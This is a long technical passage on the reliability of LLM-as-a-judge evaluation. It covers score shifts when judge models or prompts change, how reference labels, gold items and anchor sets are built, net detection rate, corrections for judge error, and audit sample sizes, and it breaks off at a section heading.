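A language model doesn't tire or lose interest. Its verdicts on a given answer vary only at random while its weights, prompt and settings stay the same. They shift when someone replaces the model, edits the prompt or alters the system that runs it, and the shift affects every verdict from then on.

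A version change can also shift scores by much more than anything in the exam studies. In Sunkavalli's data on English essays, two trained human raters differed in average severity by at most 1% of the scale. The version change with the largest effect lowered scores on Portuguese essays by 13% of the scale, which a school could have mistaken for a decline in its pupils' writing.

Teams that expect an upgrade often assume that the newer judge will be stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this assumption in the most detailed study of judge replacement so far. They describe a judge of version v as a formula that turns a piece of work x into a score:

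s_v(x) = g_v( w_v · z(x) + b_v )

Here z(x) lists assessments of the work on separate criteria, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights w_v determine how much each criterion counts, b_v is an offset, and g_v converts the total into a score. A new version can differ from the old one in any of these.

If only the offset b changes, the judge becomes stricter or more lenient on all the work. Zhang and Yang call this a change of origin. The ranking of the work stays the same, and a table that converts old scores into new ones corrects for the change.

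If the weights w change, some pieces of work swap places in the ranking. Suppose proposal A gets 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, while B gets 5 and 8. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A scores 6.8 and B scores 5.9. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, A scores 5.6 and B scores 6.8. A table that converts old scores to new ones can't correct for this, because the same old score can require two different new scores. A third proposal with 5.9 on both criteria would have tied with B under the old weights, but under the new ones it stays at 5.9 while B rises to 6.8. Zhang and Yang prove that, within their model, if the work is varied enough, a conversion that preserves the ranking exists only if the new weights are a positive multiple of the old ones.

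The third possibility is a loss of resolution, in which g becomes nearly flat. The judge then gives almost everything the same score, even if it still detects differences between pieces of work.

### Qwen, Gemma and Mistral

Zhang and Yang used 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine learning conferences between 2022 and 2026. Human reviewers had already rated each proposal's soundness and identified its weaknesses. Forty-eight of the proposals (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary) served as an anchor set. The old and new versions of three openly available models scored them with the same prompt, and the researchers chose their method of analysis before each stage of the experiment.

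| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift on the anchors | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.65 SD more lenient |
| Average shift on the wider pool | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.11 SD stricter, possibly zero | 0.45 SD more lenient |
| Gap between clean and flawed anchors | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Pairs of proposals with tied scores | 18% | 26% | 86% |
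| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |

SD (standard deviation) measures how widely the scores spread. Two of the three new judges were more lenient, so newer judges are not always stricter. Sunkavalli's five version changes also support this, since three made the judge harsher and two made it more lenient.

Zhang and Yang classify the change in Qwen's scores as mainly a shift in the scale's zero point. Gemma's average score shifted only slightly, but its ranking of the proposals changed. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter than the old one on weak proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on strong ones. This was largely an improvement, since Gemma 4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the human reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A team that froze the old version because the ranking had changed would therefore have kept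 the worse judge.

Mistral's scores became less discriminating, with the new version giving 93% of the proposals in the wider pool the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so someone reading the justifications would have had little reason to suspect that the scores were uninformative. When the researchers asked it only to list defects, it distinguished clean from flawed proposals better than its predecessor had. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores, but changing the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, did not.

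The 59% turnover in Mistral's top 30% is partly due to randomness in scoring. When the old version scored the proposals a second time, 38% of its top 30% changed. Zhang and Yang estimate that replacing the model added about 14 percentage points to the turnover that repeated scoring alone would produce. They estimate 12 points for Qwen and 35 for Gemma.

Repeated scoring would not have exposed the broken judge, either. So many of the new Mistral's scores were tied that the tie-breaking rule selected nearly the same proposals each time. Only 2.7% of its top 30% changed on the second pass, which could be mistaken for excellent consistency.

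### Why shared facts did not close the gap

A newer model might score differently because it knows more about the research. If so, giving both versions the same information should bring their scores closer. Zhang and Yang tried this with Qwen and Gemma on 128 proposals, attaching to each a short packet of facts that a third model had extracted from it. The packets narrowed the gap by 0.06 SD, with a confidence interval that included zero. Packets of general facts about the field, which contained nothing useful about the proposal, narrowed it by at least as much, so the presence of a packet seems to have mattered more than its content.

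The researchers also supplied lists of defects based on the human reviews. These appeared to help with Qwen, but a test on Mistral, planned in advance, showed no effect. The old Qwen was also easily misled. When a clean proposal came with a list of defects from a different one, the old Qwen lowered its score for the clean proposal by 0.95 points, while the new Qwen lowered it by 0.30.

This result is limited because the fact packets covered only about 5% of the weaknesses that reviewers had identified, and the lists of defects covered about 29%. An expert's summary of the relevant evidence might have brought the versions closer together, but nobody has tested that.

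The researchers fitted a straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones using 24 anchors, but it failed for both Qwen and Gemma. With 80 randomly chosen proposals, the conversion typically removed 81% of Qwen's average shift but only 25% of Gemma's. Even a line fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals' scores moved.

Zhang and Yang take this as evidence that the new judges respond differently to particular proposals. The evidence is strong for Gemma, because a second round of scoring largely reproduced the individual shifts (correlation 0.81). The correlation for Qwen was only 0.25, so much of the remaining variation was probably noise that no conversion could have removed.

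The formula also assumes that both versions assess a proposal the same way and differ only in how they convert that assessment into a score. Another language model compared the two versions' written justifications for proposals whose score had changed by at least a point. It classified the assessments as substantially the same in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. This suggests that the assessment itself had changed in most cases, although nobody checked these comparisons against human judgment.

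### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose that a team test a new judge on an anchor set before using it. The test takes about 200 calls. The team works through three questions in order.

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge stopped telling good work from bad? | More than half of the scores are identical, or clean and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 SD | Do not use the new judge |
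| Has the ranking changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less than either version's do when it scores twice | Rescore the old work or keep the old judge |
| Has the overall level moved? | The versions disagree on more than 10% of pass/fail decisions | Convert the scores, using the anchors |

The anchors need to include both work known to be clean and work known to be flawed. In simulations, 62% of random sets of eight anchors did not allow any comparison between the two. About 24 well-chosen anchors were enough for judges that still worked. For Mistral, checking the share of identical scores was more reliable than measuring the gap between clean and flawed work.

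The researchers set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, then tried them on two new pairs of judges. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and the two versions disagreed on 12.5% of pass/fail decisions. DeepSeek's larger v4 model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its smaller one. In both cases the audit recommended converting the scores. When the GPT models scored 220 other proposals, they disagreed on 33% of pass/fail decisions, and conversion reduced this to 19%.

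These trials applied only the first and third questions. On the GPT anchors, the two versions' rankings had an agreement of 0.85, lower than each version's self-agreement (0.89 and 0.92). The second question, as written, would therefore have required the team to rescore the old work instead of converting the scores. All three of the original replacements would also have failed that question, including Qwen, which Zhang and Yang treat as suitable for conversion. The test probably needs a margin, so that a slight drop in agreement doesn't trigger a full rescoring.

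The anchors also gave poor estimates of the size of a shift, overstating Gemma's and understating GPT's, which was 0.73 SD on the other proposals. An audit on one kind of work may not apply to another. When the same models reviewed 48 pieces of code, the new Mistral was much more lenient than the old one but still distinguished correct code from faulty code. Three replacements and two further pairs can disprove the rule that newer judges are stricter, but they are too few to show how often each kind of failure occurs. Nobody has yet tried the audit on a replacement that a working team made for its own reasons. As a side question, Zhang and Yang also examined replacing a judge with one from a different family, which usually disrupted the rankings even more.

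### Upgrades without gains, and edited prompts

A new version can also break the continuity of a team's measurements without making the judge more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared four sizes of the Qwen3 model and four successive releases of MiniMax on four sets of judgments. They ran 18 tests of whether one step up in size or release improved accuracy. After they allowed for the number of tests, only two showed a reliable gain, both for the step from the smallest Qwen3 to the next. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, that step raised accuracy from 46%, slightly worse than chance, to 62%. No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points.

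Two judges can be equally accurate and still give different verdicts. If a new judge corrects 40 of the old judge's mistakes and makes 40 new ones, its accuracy is unchanged but 80 verdicts are different. The new mistakes may be concentrated on one topic or one kind of answer. Stronger judges in the study were less influenced by the order of the two answers they compared, but the latest MiniMax release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when Yang and colleagues swapped the order.

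The wording of an automated judge's prompt can affect its scores as much as the choice of model. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* (2026), Yuchen Zhu had ChatGPT judge the same eight answers from Gemini under three versions of a judging prompt. The average score was 0 out of 10 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. The judge found that all eight answers lacked the required three-part structure under the first prompt, but that none lacked it under the other two. Eight answers are too few to show how common such jumps are, and the scores alone don't show which prompt led to the right judgments.

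When a judge's prompt is edited, it can be hard to tell whether the evaluator or the standard has changed, because the prompt often contains the criteria. Zhu studied edits to wording, order and emphasis that were meant to leave the task the same, so the jump from 0 to 10 counts as a change in the evaluator. It would have been a revision of the standard if someone had deliberately dropped the requirement for three parts. Zhu advises teams to fix the version of the judge's prompt and never to pool scores from different versions. A dashboard that mixed verdicts from the first and third prompts would show quality rising as the third came into use, even if every answer stayed the same.

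## What an evaluator is checked against, and how its fidelity is measured

An evaluator's fidelity is how well its verdicts match independently audited reference labels. Companies can get these labels in several ways, which differ in cost and in the mistakes they let through.

| Source | Cost | What it can show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert adjudication | High, since several skilled people judge each item | Whether a verdict follows the criteria in hard cases | The experts share a misreading, or one of them dominates |
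| Majority of several raters | Rises with every rater | How people usually read the criteria, and how divided they are | Most raters make the same mistake |
| Gold items | High to make, low to reuse | Whether a particular rater is working carefully | Raters learn to recognise them |
| Anchor set | Low after the first labelling | Whether an evaluator has changed | The items stop resembling current traffic |
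| Later outcomes | Little labelling, but a long wait | Whether an answer worked in practice | Few users report back, and other things affect the outcome |

Gold items and anchor sets reuse labels from experts or a majority, so they repeat any errors in those labels. Later outcomes are the only source in the table that doesn't depend on someone's reading of the criteria. But explicit feedback can be sparse and come mostly from a small group of users, as Luo and Gao (2026) warn in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, which describes how Meta evaluates chatbots that serve businesses' customers. Outcomes are also one-sided when a judge screens answers before customers see them. A bad answer that gets through may lead to a complaint, but nobody finds out how a customer would have reacted to a good answer that the judge blocked.

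### Adjudication

*Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) describes in unusual detail how its reference scores were produced. Two raters practised on the same 36 items and discussed the rubric, then each scored 528 AI responses alone. Once both had finished, the researchers locked the files and used rules fixed in advance to identify the disagreements that mattered. The raters settled those 100 items together, and the other 428 received the average of the two scores. Locking the files stops a rater from revising a score after seeing the other's. But the raters, both from the researchers' own institution, resolved their own disagreements, so the procedure had no way to detect a misreading they shared.

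In Luo and Gao's method, the automated judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation independently. If they agree, their label stands. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning and decides, and top annotators audit a sample of those decisions. This reserves the most expensive people for disputed items, but nobody reviews a mistake that the judge and the first reviewer share. If each misses 30% of defects, both miss 9% when their errors are independent and 30% when they miss the same defects.

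It also makes sense to measure how far people agree before treating their labels as a standard. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and language models labelled the same 90 items. The human raters agreed with a kappa of only 0.17, while two leading models from different companies reached 0.60. Scoring a judge against either human would have shown little about the judge. The researchers concluded that they needed fewer categories with checkable definitions, and that human agreement should pass a set level before anyone scores a judge against the labels. An analysis of 284 papers on evaluating long texts, cited in the Hindustan Times article, found that more than half did not report whether their reviewers agreed, and fewer than a third explained how they resolved disagreements.

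### Reviewers who see an AI's suggestion first

One seemingly inexpensive way to produce a reference is to have a person check an AI's labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this method in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, which the workers tagged with themes such as "vaccine hesitancy". Five people tagged each excerpt without help, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. Other groups of five saw tags proposed by GPT-4 or Llama, either as text or already highlighted.

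The model's suggested tags did not save workers time. Workers without suggestions took 54 seconds per excerpt on average, while those with them took 66 to 91 seconds, though that included answering an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers with suggestions felt more confident, and their labels shifted strongly towards the model's tags. Although the model had not improved, its measured performance rose significantly when the researchers scored it against these labels, because its own suggestions had influenced them.

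Simple attention checks would not have exposed the problem. Each worker also got two questions with obvious answers, and the overall failure rate was 11.6%, with no significant difference between the groups. People who were clearly reading the excerpts still followed the suggestions when several answers were plausible.

Some of the movement may have been an improvement, since models detect some things that people miss. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, found that a model had correctly tagged an Italian remark ("This doesn't look vegetarian!") that annotators had missed. The project shows annotators the model's labels only after they have recorded their own, and an expert then reviews the disagreements. This keeps the benefit of the model's suggestions while preserving an independent first judgment to compare them with. In Luo and Gao's procedure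 the first review is also blind, but the reviewer who settles disputes reads the judge's reasoning and could be swayed by it.

### How many raters each item needs

Averaging several raters' scores makes a reference more repeatable. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much:

ρ_k = k·ρ_1 / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ_1)

Here ρ_1 is the correlation between two raters' scores for the same items, and ρ_k is the reliability of the average of k raters. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark for drawings by language models, uses the formula to decide how many people should rate each drawing. In earlier data on the creativity of drawings, ρ_1 was 0.39. At that correlation, eight raters give a reliability of 0.84, and five are enough for 0.75.

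Reliability of this kind doesn't rule out a shared mistake. If 60% of all raters would judge an item correctly, a majority vote of five randomly chosen raters is right 68% of the time, and a vote of eleven is right 75% of the time. If 60% would judge it wrongly, perhaps because they don't know that a refund rule has changed, those percentages become error rates, and the larger panel is wrong more often than the smaller one.

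In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more raters per item. They built a simulator and fitted it to five sets of human ratings on topics such as toxic comments and the safety of chatbot conversations. For each simulated item, the simulator draws ratings for a human panel and two models. Model A's ratings follow the same distribution as the humans', while model B's contain added noise, so A is better by construction. The researchers then varied the number of items and ratings per item to see which combinations reliably showed that A was better.

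For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one metric, and the smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten raters per item, compared with the usual one to five. Korn and Welty (2026) explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the best way to divide ratings between items and raters depends on the metric. Adding items is generally better for measuring how often a model matches the majority vote, but measuring whether it reproduces the spread of human opinion requires more raters per item.

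This helps reconcile two earlier results. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible for the same total budget. The first study compared only one rating with two and ranked systems by their scores, while the second used metrics that account for variation between responses.

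The budget of 1,000 is probably too low, because the simulator treated every rating as coming from a new person. Real raters label many items and bring the same leanings to each. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real ratings of toxic comments, keeping together each batch of 20 comments that the same people had rated. The budget needed to compare models on accuracy rose from 500 ratings to 2,500. For a metric that uses the full spread of ratings, the budget rose from 500 to 1,000, and the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20.

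These studies are about comparing two models, so "more than ten" raters is not a rule for labelling a gold item. If an item has one right answer and the raters understand the criteria, three or five people will usually find it. Larger panels matter when the reference is meant to represent public opinion.

### What makes a good gold item

A gold item tests a rater without the rater's knowledge. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) sets two requirements for these items. The answer should be nearly certain, because an item that divides careful raters evenly can't distinguish them from careless ones. The item should also have the same format and come from the same distribution as ordinary work, so that raters treat it the same way.

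To find such items with little effort, the researchers use a reward model that estimates the probability P that people prefer the first of two answers. They keep the items with the highest |P − 1/2|, where the model is most certain, and suggest that experts then remove any doubtful ones. In most of six preference datasets, the model's predictions matched the human labels over 90% of the time on the most certain tenth of items.

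They then tried such items on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Some people got gold items chosen this way. Others got instructed questions, with a line such as "Please select the first option", which are common in surveys and easy to spot. People who answered every check correctly and people who missed at least one differed more in accuracy on ordinary items when the checks were gold items, so gold items were better at identifying careful raters.

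The two requirements conflict, however. The items on which a reward model is most confident tend to be easy, so they aren't a fair sample of ordinary work, and a rater can get them all right while missing every subtle error. The reward model may also have learned raters' shared biases. If it is confident that a long answer beats a better short one, the gold item counts against a rater who correctly chooses the short one, unless an expert removes the item first.

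A program can generate gold items instead. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) mentions this approach in its review of quality checks. For example, a company could delete the application deadline from a verified answer about a government scheme. The company then knows the correct label for certain, even though an evaluator could easily overlook the missing deadline.

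*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends between a few tens of gold items and about a hundred. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from price-guessing tasks that sets the number of gold items at the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, which gives 20 for 400 labels and 100 for 10,000. These numbers are enough to identify a rater who is guessing but not to detect a slight decline in accuracy. A rater who gets 45 of 50 gold items right has a measured accuracy of 90%, give or take about 8 percentage points. If only a tenth of the gold items are defective, those 50 include just five defects, too few to estimate a true-positive rate. Making half of them defective solves this problem and is hard for raters to notice, because if gold items make up 5% of the work and 10% of ordinary answers are defective, the overall share of defects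 rises only to 12%.

### How raters recognise gold items

If the pool of gold items is small, the same ones keep coming back and workers flag them, as Hettiachchi and colleagues report. Raters can also spot gold items by comparing notes, even if nobody sees an item twice, because a gold item goes to many people while an ordinary answer may go to only one or two. Suppose two raters have each seen 20 gold items from a pool of 50. On average they have 8 in common, and any items they share are almost certainly gold. With a pool of 2,000, they would have an average of 0.2 in common.

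Gold items give raters a reason to take care, but they measure ordinary work accurately only while raters can't tell them apart from it. Raters who know which items are gold can take care over those and rush the rest, which raises their gold scores while their ordinary work gets worse. A company therefore has to keep adding new gold items and withdraw those that many people have seen.

### Anchor sets and the cost of refreshing them

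An anchor set, by contrast, has to keep the same items and labels, because it is used to check whether an evaluator has changed. But the set becomes outdated as customers ask about new products and the refund rule changes. Engineers who test every new judge prompt on the same 200 answers also gradually tailor the prompt to those answers. The judge's score on the set can then rise while its verdicts on live traffic get worse.

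Luo and Gao therefore keep two sets of labels. Reviewers refresh the first, a tiered set, with newly adjudicated cases, and it is used to test raters and assign them to work. The second is a fixed set of expert-approved labels used to test new versions of the judge. Experts sometimes found errors in their own earlier labels, so each set needs a version number and repeated audits.

Even a few wrong reference labels limit the score an evaluator can achieve. Suppose the reference for 1,000 answers misses 10 of the 100 defective ones and wrongly marks 18 of the 900 good ones as defective. A perfect evaluator would then appear to catch 90 of 108 defects and to flag 10 of 892 good answers. Its net detection rate would be 0.82 instead of 1.

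Scores on a refreshed anchor set can't be compared directly with scores on the old one. If a judge scored 0.65 on the old set and scores 0.58 on the new one, either the judge has become worse or the new items are harder. The simplest remedy is to run the judge on both sets on the day of the switch. If it still scores 0.65 on the old set, the new items account for the difference, and future scores should be compared with 0.58. When only some labels have changed, engineers can rescore the judge's stored verdicts against the corrected labels. Sets made from cases where the judge and a reviewer disagreed are harder than ordinary traffic by design, so the error rates measured on them don't apply to live answers.

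Some research uses "anchor" to mean a baseline model rather than a set of items. Popular benchmarks compare every model's answers with those of one baseline, because comparing all pairs takes too many judgments. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested 22 possible baselines on 750 prompts with five automated judges. They also ran all 866,250 pairwise comparisons to obtain a full ranking for each judge. They then measured how closely the ranking from each baseline matched the full ranking, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

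With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, using Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model, as the baseline gave a tau of 0.96. Using OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, gave the worst result, 0.82, because o3 beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts didn't help rank the others. The weakest models were poor baselines for the same reason. The choice of baseline affected the results about as much as the choice of judge.

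An item that every version of a judge gets right can't show which version is better, so a fixed set for comparing judges needs some difficult cases, even though experts will be less sure of the correct labels. Gold items for catching careless raters should have clear answers, so one set will not serve both purposes well.

### Why agreement is not fidelity

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report what they describe as the largest systematic evaluation of automated judges to date. They tested 21 models from nine providers in about 541,000 judgments, using three benchmarks: MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons that human experts had judged; JudgeBench, with 350 items labelled for objective correctness; and RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

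On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with the humans exceeded their kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% agreement but a kappa of 0.51, so the agreement figure made it look closer to the humans than it was. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but this can explain only part of it. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.70, and with three the kappa is higher. The agreement figure excludes pairs that the humans called a tie, while kappa appears to include them, so much of the gap probably comes from ties.

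Their clearest evidence concerns consistency. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, gave almost the same verdicts when they judged the same items again, with a test–retest reliability above 0.95. Yet the order of the answers strongly influenced both. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen chose one position 69% of the time, 19 percentage points more than that. Leaving ties aside, it must have chosen the same position in both orders for at least 38% of pairs, contradicting itself on which answer was better.

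A judge's ranking also depended on the reference. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench, whose labels record human preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, whose labels record correctness. A judge chosen for its agreement with human preferences can therefore be poor at identifying correct answers.

A judge can agree highly with a set of labels while ignoring the quality they are meant to measure. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) built judges that ignored this quality, and they still reproduced 55–67% of the labels in five public datasets. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that statistics calculated without reference labels describe the items and the checklist more than the judge. It recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers on each checklist line.

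Agreement can also fall while quality improves, as Luo and Gao point out. Suppose two raters pass all 1,000 answers, of which 100 are defective. They agree on every answer but catch none of the defects. After training, each catches 70% of the defects and wrongly flags 5% of the good answers, independently of the other. Their agreement falls to 87%, but each rater's net detection rate rises from 0 to 0.65.

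### Net detection rate

The net detection rate (NDR) is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Statisticians call it Youden's J, after a 1950 paper on diagnostic tests. It is negative when the evaluator flags a larger share of good answers than of defective ones.

The equation behind the unchanged dashboard follows from the two error rates. If d is the true share of defective answers, the evaluator flags a share TPR of these and a share FPR of the remaining 1 − d, so the expected share of flags is:

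E[observed rate] = TPR × d + FPR × (1 − d) = FPR + NDR × d

The equation also shows how much of a real change appears on the dashboard. If the true defect rate halves from 10% to 5%, the judge that flagged 115 of 1,000 answers, with an NDR of 0.65, would show a fall from 11.5% to 8.25%. That 3.25-point drop is 65% of the actual 5-point drop. With an NDR of 0.30, the dashboard would show only 30% of it.

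NDR doesn't automatically change with the number of defects, but precision, the share of flags that are correct, does. This judge's precision is 61% when 10% of answers are defective. If only 1% were defective, its precision would drop to 12%, even though the judge itself hadn't changed.

NDR weights the two kinds of error equally, though they may not be equally important. A judge with rates of 95% and 30% has the same NDR, 0.65, as one with rates of 70% and 5%. If the first judge were used as a gate, it would let through only 5 of the 100 defective answers but block 270 of the 900 good ones. A company should therefore report both rates alongside NDR.

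### Recovering the true rate

Solved for d, the equation gives the correction that the engineers could try on the unchanged dashboard. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

d = (observed rate − FPR) / NDR

In practice, the company has to estimate the two error rates from answers with reference labels, and this adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes it. Leaving out their adjustments for small samples and writing s for the observed rate, the variance of the corrected figure is:

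[ s(1 − s)/n + (1 − d)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m_g + d² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m_d ] / NDR²

The judge has examined n answers, and the reference set has m_g good answers and m_d defective ones. With n = 1,000 and m_g = m_d = 100, the corrected figure is 10%, plus or minus 6.8 percentage points. Ignoring the judge's errors gives the raw figure of 11.5% a margin of only 2 points, so it looks more precise, but that range is centred on the wrong value.

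Dividing by NDR² makes the corrected estimate much less precise when the judge is weak. If the judge caught only 35% of defects, its NDR would be 0.30 and the margin would grow to 14 points. The company could then conclude little more than that the defect rate was below a quarter.

Adjusting the mix of good and defective reference answers reduces the uncertainty a little. About three-quarters of the uncertainty in the first example comes from the false-positive rate, because that rate applies to the 90% of answers that are good. With 160 good and 40 defective reference answers, the margin shrinks from 6.8 to 6.0 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

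A company with 200 human labels could also ignore the judge. If people checked 200 randomly chosen answers and found 10% defective, the margin of error would be 4.2 points, narrower than for either corrected figure. Lee and colleagues likewise found that, on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers, none of the seven judges they examined beat the same number of human labels alone, although stronger judges came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did beat them on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The correction is most useful when the company can reuse the reference labels for many later batches, which requires the judge's error rates to stay the same.

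Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the defect rate estimated from human labels and uses the judge to adjust it. Suppose people find 9% of 200 randomly chosen answers defective. The judge flags 10% of those 200 but 11.5% of all traffic, so the sample was probably slightly better than average. The method adds a fraction of the 1.5-point difference to the human estimate of 9%. For this judge, the best fraction is about 0.57 if there is plenty of other traffic, which gives 9.9%. The margin of error falls from 4.2 points to about 3.3.

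Lee and colleagues show in simulations that standard prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the share of defects in the labelled sample differs from the share in the traffic, but the Rogan–Gladen correction does not. The Rogan–Gladen correction becomes biased when the judge's error rates change. Prediction-powered inference therefore suits a fresh random sample, and the Rogan–Gladen correction suits an older reference set, provided that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes as before.

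### Error rates that no longer hold

Outdated error rates distort the corrected defect rate more when the judge is weak. Suppose the false-positive rate rises unnoticed from 5% to 7%, while the true defect rate stays at 10%. The correction now gives 12.8% for the judge with an NDR of 0.65 and 16% for the one with an NDR of 0.30. More traffic narrows the interval around the wrong figure without correcting it.

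A judge's error rates can differ between two models it grades, even on the same day. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-subject exam for language models. Its NDR was 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. On mathematics questions, they were closer, at 0.40 and 0.52. When the study applied one set of error rates to both models, one comparison ranked the less accurate model ahead, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie.

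In simulations with a weak judge and a large difference in NDR between the models, the shared correction was worse than no correction. The study therefore recommends measuring NDR separately for each model before comparing them, which uses up some of the labelling effort that sharing was meant to save. Luo and Gao list more occasions for measuring it again: any change to the product, the traffic, the guidelines, the way reference labels are made, the judge's prompt or the model behind it.

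## How much to audit and when to raise an alarm

Suppose an automated judge has graded 10,000 answers, and a company wants to know whether at least 5% of the verdicts are wrong. It can audit the judge by having someone independently re-judge a random sample of verdicts, and the sample can be quite small. If 5% of the verdicts are wrong, each one sampled has a 95% chance of being correct, so the chance that 59 are all correct is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. A sample of 59 therefore has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error.

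For any other error rate p, the sample that gives the same 95% chance is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, an auditor needs to check about 3/p randomly chosen verdicts, where p is the judge's error rate. The exact numbers are 29 verdicts for an error rate of 10%, 149 for 2% and 299 for 1%. The total number of verdicts the judge has given hardly affects these figures, provided it is much larger than the sample.

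Financial auditors choose sample sizes in much the same way. Under guidance from the inspector general of the US housing department (HUD OIG, 2011), auditors choose a confidence level of 90, 95 or 99% and a tolerable error rate of 5–10%, and expect to find no errors in the sample. At 90% confidence and a 5% tolerable error rate, they need a sample of 45 items.

But a plan that allows no errors often fails good evaluators. A judge that is wrong only 1% of the time would fail an audit of 59 verdicts 45% of the time. Auditors can instead take a larger sample and allow a few errors. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, from an accountants' audit guide, lists how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If an auditor finds no errors in 200 items, the upper limit is 1.5%. With 5 errors, it is 5.2%, about twice the observed rate of 2.5%.

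### The Safe RLHF rule

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes how one training project decided whether to accept labels from contractors. The contractors judged the helpfulness and harmlessness of a chatbot's answers, and the labelling firm's quality team reviewed each batch. The researchers then re-judged at least 10% of the batch and accepted it if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. Two researchers had to approve a rejection. The researchers did not demand full agreement because it was unrealistic and too expensive, and because it might have pushed the contractors towards the researchers' own biases.

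The rule's reliability depends on how many labels the researchers check. The table shows how often a batch would pass, assuming the batch is much larger than the sample.

| True agreement in the batch | 20 checked | 50 checked | 100 checked | 200 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 96% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 68% | 62% | 58% | 56% |
| 85% | 40% | 22% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 21% | 5% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |

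If the researchers check 50 labels and allow up to five disagreements, a batch with a true agreement rate of 85% still passes about 22% of the time. Allowing only three disagreements would cut this to 5%, but they would then reject 24% of batches with 95% agreement, up from 4%. To reduce both kinds of mistake, they would need to check more labels.

A fixed percentage is therefore an odd way to set the sample size. Auditing 10% means checking 20 labels in a 200-item batch but 200 in a 2,000-item batch, so bad work is far more likely to pass in a small batch. Checking 100 labels in every batch would make the audit equally strict for both. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about software teams that release some changes based on automated tests alone. The fewer changes a team releases, the larger the share it has to audit to learn anything.

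The rule also has the same weakness as raw agreement. Suppose 10% of answers are defective and a rater passes everything unread. A check of 50 labels would still accept that rater's batch 62% of the time. Checking good and defective answers separately would expose the rater at once.

### Random and stratified samples

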